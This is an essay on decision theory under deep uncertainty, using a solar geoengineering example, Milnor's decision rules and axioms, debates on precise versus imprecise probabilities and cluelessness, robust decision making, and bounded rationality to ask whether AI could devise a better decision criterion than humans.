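# Whether AI Could Surpass Human Judgement in Decisions Under Uncertainty

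## Decisions under uncertainty and three ways to do better than a human

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Much of it concerns decision criteria, which are rules that rank options, or permit some and rule out others, given what the decider believes and values. The standard criterion is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Insurers and casinos use this criterion. Philosophers, economists and policy analysts still dispute whether it also suits a government setting policy on a new technology, when there are no trustworthy probabilities and some possible results may not have occurred to anyone.

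Some people expect artificial intelligence to settle the dispute over how to choose under uncertainty. They think that although humans have not found a clear rule, a much more capable intelligence might, and that its rule might be one people cannot yet imagine, much as nobody in 1850 could have imagined relativity or quantum mechanics. Parts of this view have appeared in print. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) sketches an argument about the dangers of AI in which machines overtake the smartest humans and then become much more intelligent than "any human or human institution". Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses the example of chess, where a novice cannot imagine everything that a strong program might do. But a chess program finds its surprising moves under a fixed rule about what counts as winning, so the example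 is weaker support than it seems for the idea that AI could find a new decision criterion.

Limits on machine reasoning don't rule out AI surpassing human judgement, because a machine can be limited and still be much less limited than a human policymaker. The usual objection draws on bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's account of choice by agents with limited information, time and computing capacity, which applies to machines too. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) argues that a large policy problem has more possible futures than any computer could work through, and that some relevant facts would stay unknown even with infinite computing power. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* adds that early AGIs (machines with roughly the full range of human abilities) may fail to conceive of some relevant possibilities at all. Pilditch nonetheless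 thinks better-than-human performance is feasible, although he thinks deep uncertainty rules out optimal performance.

So a lot depends on what "better" means, and pinning that down takes a little apparatus.

### The decision problem

A decision problem consists of options, states of the world, outcomes, and the values the decider puts on those outcomes, which theorists usually call utilities. States of the world are conditions outside the decider's control that affect the outcome. Each option combined with each state yields an outcome. Thoma's *Decision Theory* sets this out as a table with options as rows and states as columns.

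Suppose a government is deciding whether to launch a programme of solar geoengineering, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to send a little sunlight back into space and cool the planet. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* uses it as a leading example of choice in partial ignorance. The numbers below are invented.

| | Particles would leave the rains alone | Particles would disrupt the rains |
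|---|---|---|
| Launch | Cooler planet, normal harvests: 100 | Cooler planet, failed harvests: −60 |
| Wait | Warming continues: 40 | Warming continues: 40 |

To get the expected value of an option, multiply the value of each outcome by the probability of its state and add up the results:

EV(option) = p(state 1) × value(outcome 1) + p(state 2) × value(outcome 2) + …

If the government thinks it 70% likely that the particles would not disrupt the rains, launching has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−60) = 52. Waiting has an expected value of 40, so the government should launch. The break-even probability is 62.5%, below which waiting is better.

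### From risk to unawareness

The calculation took 0.7 as given. In decision theory, risk is uncertainty in which the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as in roulette. The 0.7 would describe a risk in this sense only if the government had something like a long record of earlier programmes, with the rains holding in seven out of ten. No such record exists. Large volcanic eruptions release similar particles and partly inspired the idea, but nobody has tried it at the scale needed to counter climate change.

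The government faces deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) from the research institute RAND, defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Later writers, including Pilditch, have adopted this definition. Geoengineering could easily involve all three problems. One climate model might predict that the particles would weaken the monsoon, while another predicts that they would not. Scientists who trust the same model might still disagree about the probabilities of its inputs. And climate science cannot determine how many failed harvests in one country a cooler summer in another would justify.

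Suppose that serious estimates of the chance that the rains hold range from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected value of launching then ranges from 20 to 68. The value of waiting, 40, falls within that range, so expected value alone no longer determines which option to choose.

The definition also covers disagreement. A government may face deep uncertainty even when each of its advisers is quite sure of a probability, because they are sure of different ones. A machine that produced a single firm estimate would only add one more to these, unless the parties had reason to accept it over their own.

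AI policy poses much the same problem. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes regulators as persistently short of information and working under deep uncertainty, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public governance cannot depend on one forecast of progress through 2030. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), policies that ignore this tend to fail either because the parties cannot agree on assumptions and nothing happens, or because they settle on a plan that stops working when the future differs from what they planned for.

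Deep uncertainty can leave all the columns of the table in place, but unawareness removes some of them, because there are possibilities the decider has not thought of at all, or only in outline. Steele and Stefánsson point out that when Iceland got its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a viable alternative, and the effect of burning coal on the climate played no part in the decision. Hydropower was arguably the right choice, but the people who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

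Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness broadly. On their account, a decider is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision as things stand, without gathering more evidence or thinking further. Unawareness therefore includes absent-mindedness as well as lacking the concept altogether. A machine with a large memory and no lapses of attention could plausibly remove much of the absent-minded kind, but perfect recall helps less with an idea that nobody has yet had.

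A government can also suspect that it is missing something. Steele and Stefánsson represent this by adding a column headed "??" to the table, for contingencies that the decider cannot properly describe. Say the government gives that column a probability of 0.1, scales down the other two in proportion, and for simplicity keeps the value of waiting at 40 throughout. Launching now has an expected value of 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × v, or 46.8 + 0.1v, where v is the value of launching if one of those contingencies occurs. Launching is the better choice if v is above −68. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) supplies formal foundations for this kind of reasoning, with beliefs about the chance of discovering unknown consequences and utilities for consequences that are currently unimaginable. The government can therefore still calculate expected values, but it is much less clear how it could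 justify a value for v.

According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Leonard Savage, who laid down the principles of the modern theory of decisions under uncertainty, held that the theory was valid only in a "small world", where it is always feasible to look before you leap. By that standard, the theory is not valid for a government considering geoengineering, because the government cannot always look before it leaps.

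### Better beliefs, better application, better criterion

A machine could improve on the government's judgement by improving the inputs to the calculation, carrying it out more competently, or replacing the rule behind it. People often conflate these, and most of the argument about whether AI could surpass humans here depends on which one is meant.

The simplest way to do better is to have more accurate beliefs. Suppose a system with a better climate model and a record of accurate estimates puts the chance that the rains hold at 0.55 instead of 0.7. The expected value of launching drops from 52 to 28, so the government should wait, even though the decision rule and the values haven't changed. Spotting a side effect that everyone had missed, and so moving it out of the "??" column, also improves beliefs.

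It is easy to set the human benchmark too low. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, shows how a model that only imitates people can do better than the average person. People's answers vary, so a model that consistently gives the average answer will have a smaller error than its typical source. It will also tend to answer questions about water the way hydrologists do, since hydrologists write much of what is written about water. Neither effect necessarily makes it better than a good hydrologist. For beliefs, the benchmark should be the best experts, including their pooled forecasts, which were more accurate than the same people's individual forecasts in the tournaments that Pilditch reviews.

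Better application means making better use of a criterion that everyone already accepts. Real governments have far more than two options. They can vary the dose, the latitude and the start date, and set conditions for stopping. Lempert and colleagues designed their method for this kind of problem. People choose the criterion, in this case robustness, which means that a strategy should perform reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. A computer then runs candidate strategies through hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches for those in which a favoured strategy fails.

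New heuristics also belong in this category. Thoma notes that expected utility theory could be a good standard for judging decisions but a bad guide to making them, if most people calculate poorly and do better with simple heuristics. An AI system might well discover a heuristic that no human has thought of. If people judge that heuristic by how closely its choices approach maximum expected value, the system has found a better way of applying the old criterion, however unfamiliar the heuristic looks.

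For application, the benchmark should be a well-run institution with its analysts and software, rather than an unaided individual, because ministries and companies have had computers for decades. The institution should be well run because outperforming a dysfunctional one would not prove much. Pilditch observes that organisations often waste their extra resources through conflicting incentives, slow procedures and ways of reaching agreement that have little to do with accuracy.

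Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* proposes two tests, one for an agent's beliefs and one for its strategy. An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well, under its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Doing well here means achieving utility or expected utility, so an agent could pass both tests relative to all of humanity without contributing anything to the question of whether expected utility is the right measure.

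A better criterion would help answer that question. It would be a rule that decision-makers had good reason to adopt in place of the existing ones, without changing their beliefs or values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* surveys the rivals to expected utility that philosophers have proposed as accounts of how people ought to choose.

A system can have excellent beliefs and apply its decision rule flawlessly but still lack a better criterion for choosing. Suppose the government has the best system it could reasonably ask for. The system's climate modelling narrows the range of probabilities from 0.5–0.8 to 0.6–0.7, the evidence does not support narrowing it further, and its arithmetic is perfect. Launching now has an expected value between 36 and 52, against 40 for waiting, and the break-even probability of 0.625 is still inside the range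 of probabilities. A cautious rule, which judges each option by its lowest expected value, favours waiting, by 40 to 36. A rule that uses the midpoint of the range favours launching, by 44 to 40. The system can compute both results, but nothing in its climate model or arithmetic is a reason to prefer one rule to the other. Its developers could build in the cautious rule, and the system would then give a definite recommendation, but the developers would have chosen the rule themselves.

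Better beliefs can sometimes make the choice of rule irrelevant. If the evidence had narrowed the range to 0.65–0.7, launching would have been the better choice under both the cautious rule and the midpoint rule. Better forecasting might therefore provide some of what people hope to get from a new criterion. But this requires evidence, which is missing for the contingencies in the "??" column.

For decision criteria, the right benchmark for an AI is the research community that produced the existing rules and the objections to them. The average person is no benchmark, since hardly anyone has a worked-out rule for deep uncertainty. The best individual expert is too low a bar, because a system that could explain every existing rule and apply each without error would match or beat any living decision theorist at those tasks without having added a new rule.

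## Why no existing decision criterion is clearly right

Rules for choosing without probabilities disagree even about very small problems. In an example by the mathematician John Milnor, four of the best-known rules each pick a different option. The example belongs to work he began in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum, and published in final form in 1954. In the table, the decider picks a row without any information about which of the four states holds. The last four columns are calculated from the payoffs.

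| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| a3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| a4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The Laplace rule gives every state the same probability and maximises expected value. It picks a1, whose average payoff is 1.25, compared with 1 for each of the others. Maximin compares only the worst cases, so it picks a2, the only option whose payoff is never 0.

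Hurwicz's rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in a series of short notes in 1951. If w is the weight on the best outcome, the four options score 2w, 1, 4w and 3w, so a3 wins when w is above 1/4. When w is below 1/4, a2 wins, as it does under maximin.

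An option's regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff available in the same state. In State 2 the best payoff is 4, and a1 falls short by 2, so its regret is 2. Under minimax regret, the decider chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is a4. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend this rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

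It is odd that a4 wins under any rule, because tossing a fair coin between a1 and a3 has expected payoffs of 1, 3, 0 and 0.5 in the four states, which are at least as good as a4's in every state. So whatever the probabilities are, either a1 or a3 has an expected value at least as high as a4's. Someone who trusts expected value will count this against the regret rule, but a politician facing voters might still prefer a4 because its payoff is never more than 1 below the best available.

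Maximality is a rule for deciders with imprecise probabilities, whose beliefs form a set of probability functions instead of a single one. It permits an option unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set. Since the decider here knows nothing, the set contains every possible probability function, including those that are certain of one state. Maximality therefore rules out an option only if some alternative has a better outcome in all four states. No option in the table is worse than another in every state, so maximality permits all four, which reflects how little the decider knows but doesn't help her choose.

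### The axioms and where they conflict

Milnor also approached the problem from the other end. He listed properties that one might want any such rule to have, and worked out which rules have them. In plain words, the main ones are:

- Ordering: the rule puts all the options in a single consistent ranking, with ties allowed.
- Symmetry: it makes no difference how the decider labels the options and states.
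- Domination: an option that pays more in every state ranks higher.
- Continuity: a vanishingly small change in the payoffs cannot reverse a strict preference.
- Linearity: changing the unit or the zero point of the value scale leaves the ranking alone.
- Row adjunction: adding a new option doesn't change how the old ones rank against each other.
- Bonus invariance: adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state doesn't change the ranking.
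- Column duplication: splitting one state into two identical states doesn't change the ranking.
- Convexity: if two options tie, tossing a coin between them is no worse than either.

Each of the rules above violates at least one of these conditions, though most of the conditions look harmless. The Laplace rule violates column duplication. Suppose the decider splits State 2 into two versions that differ only in whether it rains in another country. The rule now assigns equal probability to five states, so a1 averages 1.4 and a3 averages 1.6. The rule therefore switches to a3, even though nothing relevant has changed.

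Maximin and Hurwicz's rule break bonus invariance. Suppose a donor promises a decision-maker an extra 2 in State 3 and an extra 1 in State 4, whatever she chooses. Option a1 then yields 2 in every state, and the maximin choice changes from a2 to a1. The choice under Hurwicz's rule also changes to a1 if the weight on the best case is between 1/4 and 1/2. Yet the bonus is the same for every option, so it is hard to see why it should change her choice.

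Minimax regret violates row adjunction. If we add an option a5 that pays 3 in State 4 and nothing in the other states, the largest regret for a4 rises to 3 while the largest regret for a1 stays at 2, so the rule switches from a4 to a1. Adding a5 changes the decision even though the rule ranks a5 last, with a largest regret of 4.

Maximality gives up ordering. It sorts options into permitted and not permitted, and two permitted options need not be equally good.

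Milnor's results imply that no rule can have all of these properties. Only the Laplace rule satisfies ordering, symmetry, domination, row adjunction and bonus invariance together, and it fails column duplication. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves a similar result without bonus invariance, which one could reject because a cautious person may reasonably act differently once the donor has removed the danger. His version uses a slightly stronger domination principle, on which one option is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

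The proof is short. Suppose there are two states, x pays 2 and 1, and y pays 1 and 2. By symmetry, x and y tie. Now split the second state in two and add a third option, z:

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

By column duplication and row adjunction, x and y still tie. Options y and z differ only in that their payoffs in States 1 and 2b are swapped, so by symmetry they tie too, and x must therefore tie with z. But z has the same payoffs as x in States 1 and 2b and a higher payoff in State 2a, so z must also be better than x, and the conditions contradict each other.

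Fixing one flaw in a decision rule tends to introduce another. Maximin fails the stronger domination principle because it treats an option that yields 1 in every state as no worse than one that yields 1, 1, 1 and 50. Leximin repairs this by breaking ties on the second-worst case, then the third-worst, and so on, but Gustafsson notes that it violates column duplication.

These theorems apply to any decider, however intelligent. No rule meets all of Gustafsson's conditions, so greater intelligence won't help anyone find one. A very capable reasoner could still find a good argument for giving up one of the conditions, or a better way of stating it. Gustafsson discusses one reformulation, which counts two states as distinct only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. This would stop the decider from splitting states at will, but he expects it would vastly increase the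 number of states, and he doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

The theorems also concern decisions under ignorance, because their symmetry condition applies only when the decider has no reason to think one state more likely than another. If the decider has evidence about the states, the theorems may not apply.

### The case for precise probabilities

One response is that the decider should not have left out the probabilities. Savage showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she ranks options as if she were maximising expected utility with a single probability function, even where she has no statistics. One of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same result in some state, what that result is should not affect the choice between them.

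The other main argument is that people who don't maximise expected utility can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose a ministry can't decide among the Laplace rule, maximin and Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 1/4 on the best case, so when it compares two options it prefers the one that most of the rules rank higher. Let A pay 0, 24 and 4 in three states, B pay 4, 11 and 10, and C pay 2, 20 and 2. The Laplace rule ranks them A, B, C. Maximin ranks them B, C, A, and Hurwicz's rule ranks them C, A, B. The ministry therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it held B, it would pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B, which would leave it with B again and three fees poorer.

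Philosophers call this a money pump. An expected utility maximiser is immune to this one because she assigns each option a single number, so her preferences cannot form a cycle. The argument has less force against maximality, which leaves some options unranked. A decider who follows it may swap A for an unranked B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A, but she can also remember that she gave up A and refuse the second swap.

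Savage's theorem also leaves open where the probabilities come from. In the geoengineering example, a government that put the chance that the rains hold at 0.5 should wait, and one that put it at 0.8 should launch. Both could satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The theorem gives the government a reason to assign some probability, but it doesn't settle its advisers' disagreement about which one.

### The case for imprecise probabilities

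The economist Frank Knight held that numerical probabilities do not apply when the decision-maker doesn't know the relevant statistical frequencies. Ellsberg's best-known example suggests that not knowing them affects how people behave, which many people doubted when he wrote *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*.

Ellsberg's *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* describes four gambles on the colour of one ball drawn from an urn. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In each gamble, some colours pay $100 and the others pay nothing.

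| Gamble | Colours that pay | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 30 |
| II | Black | Between 0 and 60 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 30 and 90 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 60 |

People most commonly prefer I to II and IV to III. No single probability function can explain both choices. Preferring I to II implies that black is less likely than red, but preferring IV to III implies the opposite, since III and IV pay the same if the ball is yellow. These choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Yellow pays $0 under both I and II and $100 under both III and IV, so it should not affect either choice.

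Ellsberg adds that maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret do not fit the pattern either. A cautious rule that uses imprecise probabilities does fit it. If the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60, the lowest expected values of gambles I to IV are about $33, $0, $33 and $67. Comparing these figures ranks I above II and IV above III.

A defender of Savage could say that people are making a mistake, and that they should change their minds once somebody points out the inconsistency, as they would with an arithmetic error. But preferring I to II and IV to III is not obviously foolish, because in both cases people choose the gamble whose odds they know.

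The other argument for imprecision is that precise numbers are often arbitrary. If the evidence about the monsoon supports only a range of 0.5 to 0.8, then a government that settles on 0.63 has no reason to prefer it to 0.62. Since the break-even probability is 0.625, that arbitrary difference would determine whether the government launches.

A decider who represents her beliefs by the whole range avoids an arbitrary choice of number, but she still needs a rule for acting on those beliefs, and the choice of rule is arbitrary too. Maximality permits both launching and waiting. The cautious rule favours waiting, so a decider who follows it in effect acts as if the most pessimistic adviser were right.

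### Mogensen and DiGiovanni on cluelessness

For some decisions, the range of reasonable probabilities could be so wide that maximality permits almost any option. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that people who try to do the most good over the long run are in this situation.

One of his examples is a donor choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The bed nets look much better if one counts only the lives they save. But saving lives also affects the size of the population, which could affect economic growth, technology, farmed animals and eventually the risk of human extinction. These indirect effects may well be larger than the direct one. Even the effect on population size is uncertain, because studies of how saving lives affects birth rates use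 different methods and have different weaknesses.

Maximality permits the donor to give to either charity if her evidence does not rule out probability functions on which Make-A-Wish does more good overall. Mogensen thinks the problem also affects efforts to prevent extinction, including work on risks from AI, because their long-run results unfold too slowly for anyone to check. He concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that takes long-run effects seriously, reflects how uncertain they are, and still supports the usual rankings of charities.

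The argument depends on both the very wide range and maximality, and one could reject either. A critic might say that the same reasoning would leave us clueless about our own interests, when walking into traffic is plainly a bad idea. A defender can answer that a person's own future is short and gives her feedback. She can leave a job that turns out badly, but she can't correct an effect on people born in a thousand years. Alternatively, the donor could save her money until the evidence improves, although that gives more power to future decision-makers who might use it badly.

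I think the conclusion is also some evidence against maximality, at least for people who are more confident that bed nets are the better choice than that maximality is correct.

Anthony DiGiovanni reaches a stronger conclusion in a series of online essays about unawareness. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), a reply to him, sets out his argument in three premises about preferences that rest on an impartial comparison of everything an action might lead to.

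According to the normative premise, such a preference is justified only if there is reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give action A the higher expected value. It is not enough for A to seem good by some rule of thumb.

The conceptual premise is that if someone's picture of the consequences of two actions is coarse enough, she has no reason to prefer one to the other. The actions are then incomparable, which is different from being equally good. She shouldn't invent precise expected values to compare them, and she shouldn't always force herself to make a best guess.

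The empirical premise is that everyone's picture of the consequences is that coarse for any pair of actions, because there are many possible consequences nobody has considered in much detail, if at all. It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

DiGiovanni uses an open letter calling for a pause in AI development to show how incomparability differs from a tie. Suppose someone has no idea whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and the number of signatures then grows from 34,000 to 40,000. If the two sides had been exactly balanced, the extra signatures should tip her towards a pause. DiGiovanni thinks they arguably should not, because such a small piece of evidence still leaves her with no idea which effect a pause would have.

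The 2026 reply distinguishes cluelessness from ordinary difficulty. Someone facing a difficult question has not answered it yet, whereas cluelessness implies that nobody could realistically form a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated. The reply also questions the inference that credences should be imprecise because any precise number would be arbitrary. Even if no general procedure yields a credence of 0.63, the evidence may still support 0.63 better than other numbers. On this view, people should use their best judgement, and they can be more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than that all three of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

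The reply also objects to the normative premise, using an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you cannot rank a mountain holiday and a beach holiday, even if someone adds $20 to one of them. The tickets are in two closed bags, you don't know which is in which, and one bag also contains $20. It seems clear that you should take the bag with the money, even though you know you would no longer be able to rank the two once you saw the tickets. If so, a preference can be reasonable even when you know you would not hold it if you were better informed. The example works because the bags are otherwise alike. The reply concedes that the choice is less straightforward when there are considerations on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh them, which is the case DiGiovanni has in mind.

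A critic commenting on the reply imagines someone whose best guess is that nuclear war would be good in the long run, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful, and asks why anyone should trust one guess over the other. The answer given is that no neutral procedure can settle this, and that people have to judge for themselves which claims are more credible. That seems right about nuclear war, but it is less reassuring when thoughtful people look at the same claims and disagree.

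A stronger argument for best guesses is that people should act as if they had precise probabilities, even when they cannot state them, because unawareness affects every decision. People eat sandwiches without being able to list every way a sandwich might kill them. Geopolitical forecasters also face possibilities they haven't thought of, yet they give precise probabilities, and some are reliably more accurate than others. DiGiovanni replies that people understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely, while nobody has a comparable record for the far future. The main question is how far a good record on near-term questions carries over to questions whose answers nobody will see. Whether a more capable reasoner could escape unawareness is a separate question.

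### Robust decision making

Analysts who advise governments cannot wait for this dispute to end. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues use to test strategies against many simulated futures, is one of several methods meant to work without agreed probabilities. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad explains that analysts might score each policy by its regret or by how often a city floods under it. They then use the failures to design new policies and to identify which differences between futures matter, and repeat the process until the improvements become small or the analysis gets too expensive.

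Thorstad's main example is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan London's flood defences for a century. Building the walls too low would leave historic areas exposed, while making them too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead, so the planners supplemented traditional methods with ideas from this newer family.

The geoengineering example shows how finding a better option can make the government's decision much easier without changing its decision rules. Suppose the analysis finds a third option, a small programme that stops at the first sign of trouble, worth 70 if the rains hold and 20 if they don't. If the chance that the rains hold is between 0.5 and 0.8, the programme's expected value is between 45 and 60. Waiting is worth 40, so even maximality now rules it out. A full launch has an expected value between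 20 and 68. The most the government could lose in expected value by choosing the small programme over a full launch is 8, compared with 25 for the opposite choice.

When no such option is found, the methods still require a choice of standard. Info-gap decision theory, another of these methods, starts from a best guess and measures how wrong it could be before an option stops being satisfactory. With a best guess of 0.7 and a satisfactory value of 30, launching is acceptable as long as the true probability is at least 0.5625. Waiting is acceptable whatever the probability, so it is more robust. If the satisfactory value is 45 instead, launching is more robust, because it reaches 45 when the probability is at least about 0.656 and waiting never does. The theory does not determine which threshold is right.

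Thorstad argues that these methods are best understood as heuristics for institutions. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of working out what to do. He gives four reasons for putting robust decision making and its relatives among the procedures:

- They deliberately ignore some relevant information.
- They draw only some of the conclusions that the information supports.
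- They combine the search for options with the choice between them.
- They include detailed advice on how to build the model in the first place.

A criterion of rightness has no need to save effort, and would not normally include instructions on when to consult experts.

This lets Thorstad answer people who ask why governments don't just maximise expected utility. A good standard for judging decisions can be a bad guide to making them, as Thoma also notes. If Thorstad is right, a machine that greatly improved these methods would help people apply a criterion better, but it wouldn't show which criterion is right. His argument is convincing about the methods as analysts use them, but less decisive about the choice rules inside them, since someone could still defend minimax regret as an account of what makes a decision right.

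### What a clear rule would have to achieve

In his *Review of Thrall, Coombs, Davis, eds., Decision Processes*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes called the results in Milnor's chapter of that volume definitive. His general impression of decision theory was that "the easy plums have all been plucked". A new rule would have to do several things that existing rules do not.

A clearly right decision rule for complete ignorance would have to come with a reason to reject whichever of Gustafsson's conditions it breaks. Any such rule will break at least one, so breaking one doesn't disqualify it, but the fact that a rule breaks a condition is not a reason to think the condition is wrong. The reason should have some appeal to people who have not already accepted the rule.

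A decision criterion's recommendations should not depend on anything the decider can set as she likes. The Laplace rule depends on how she divides up the states, Hurwicz's rule on a weight, and info-gap theory on a threshold. A new rule could include such a setting if it also explained how to choose it. Without that explanation, two governments with the same evidence and values could both adopt the rule and still disagree.

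A clearly right criterion would also have to cover possibilities nobody has described. It might do this by justifying a value for the "??" column, or by showing when a decider can reasonably leave that column out. DiGiovanni's argument and the replies to it are largely about whether a criterion can do either.

An adequate decision criterion would not have to pick a single option every time. Sometimes the evidence may permit two options, and a rule could clearly permit both. But it would need a justification for permitting those two and not others. It also could not permit nearly everything whenever the stakes are long-term, or it would be no more useful to Mogensen's donor than maximality is.

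The narrowed version of the geoengineering problem, in which the cautious rule favours waiting and the midpoint rule favours launching, would be a fair test of a new criterion. The criterion would have to give the government a reason to side with one of the two rules, or to treat both options as permissible, without assuming caution or the midpoint from the start.

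## Bounded rationality and the argument that machines are bounded too

The criteria discussed so far all assume that the decider can work out what they recommend. To maximise expected value, she needs a value for every outcome, a probability for every state and enough time to do the arithmetic. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that there was no evidence that people did this, or could, in choices of any complexity. He wanted an account of rational choice that fitted the information and computing capacity of real organisms.

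One of Herbert Simon's examples is a person selling a house. She decides in advance that she will accept $15,000 or more, and this threshold is her aspiration level. She has to accept or refuse each offer before she sees the next, so she takes the first that reaches $15,000. She would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but she never gets to choose between two such offers. Choosing the first option that is good enough is called satisficing, a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing".

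Simon's decision-maker first decides which outcomes would satisfy her, then searches for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. If such options are easy to find, her aspiration level rises. If they are hard to find, it falls, or she searches more widely. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to limit themselves to the listed options and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event. The small geoengineering programme that stops at the first sign of trouble is an option of this kind.

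Satisficing can cost surprisingly little. Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day she must take whatever comes. In an appendix, Simon shows that the best acceptance price on any day equals what she can expect to get if she refuses and then continues optimally, so she can work backwards:

- On day three she expects $15,000.
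- On day two she should therefore hold out for at least $15,000, which makes her expected price at the start of that day $16,000.
- On day one she should refuse anything below $16,000. Her expected price for the whole sale is about $16,667.

A seller who takes the first offer of $15,000 or more expects about $16,333. That is 2% less than the optimal seller expects, but she doesn't need to know the probabilities, which the optimal seller must know in almost complete detail. A machine with good data on house prices could earn the extra 2% and still be a bounded reasoner.

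Simon meant his theory to apply to machines as well as people. He suggested that it might guide the design of computers and help with choices that seemed far beyond any computer then foreseeable. Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, points out that Simon spent the later decades of his career in AI research and never intended bounded rationality as a defence of human intuition against machines.

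People who say that AI is subject to bounded rationality are therefore reading Simon correctly. However, he also distinguished how an organism should act within its limits from how its capabilities could be increased. He added that judging which of two decision procedures is more rational usually requires a broader criterion that treats both as approximations. Asking whether machines can surpass human judgement requires that kind of comparison, and the fact that both are limited doesn't settle it.

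### Bounded optimality and resource rationality

Simon described how a limited reasoner can do well enough, but he gave no general standard for the best it could do. Russell and Subramanian supply one in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They start from perfect rationality, which means maximising expected utility at every instant, given the information so far. No agent achieves this in a non-trivial environment, because calculation takes time. A chess program that will always find the right move eventually is useless if it takes 10^50 times too long.

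Their solution is to judge programs instead of individual actions. Bounded optimality is the standard met by the program that performs best on given hardware in a given environment:

best program = the program *l*, among all those that machine *M* can run, with the highest V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Here V is the expected value of running program *l* on machine *M* in environment *E*. A real computer can always meet this standard, because its memory can hold only finitely many programs and at least one must have the highest V.

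Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with three decision procedures that differ in quality and running time. The last column is for a machine twice as fast.

| Procedure | Quality of its decision | Time on the original machine | Time on the faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

If the deadline is four seconds, the original machine has time only for procedure A, so its best program scores 0.2. The faster machine has time for procedure C and scores 0.7. Both machines are bounded and are running the best program they can, but the faster one makes much better decisions.

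Extra speed does not always help. If the deadline is ten seconds, both machines can finish procedure C, and both score 0.7. A fast machine whose program always stops after procedure A scores only 0.2, so the original machine outscores it whenever the deadline is five seconds or more.

Better programs can also improve decisions without new hardware. Russell and Subramanian modelled a machine that sorts mail by reading handwritten addresses, where the exact arrival time of each letter is uncertain. A well-chosen sequence of neural networks, with quick ones ahead of slower ones, did about 7% better than the best single network when about six letters arrived per minute, the rate at which both performed best overall. So anyone arguing that AI cannot outperform people would have to consider better methods as well as faster chips.

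Resource rationality applies a similar standard to people. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) treats human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. In a talk titled *Humans*, Griffiths says that a rational agent, human or computer, uses the algorithm that best balances the expected utility of its actions against the computation needed to choose them.

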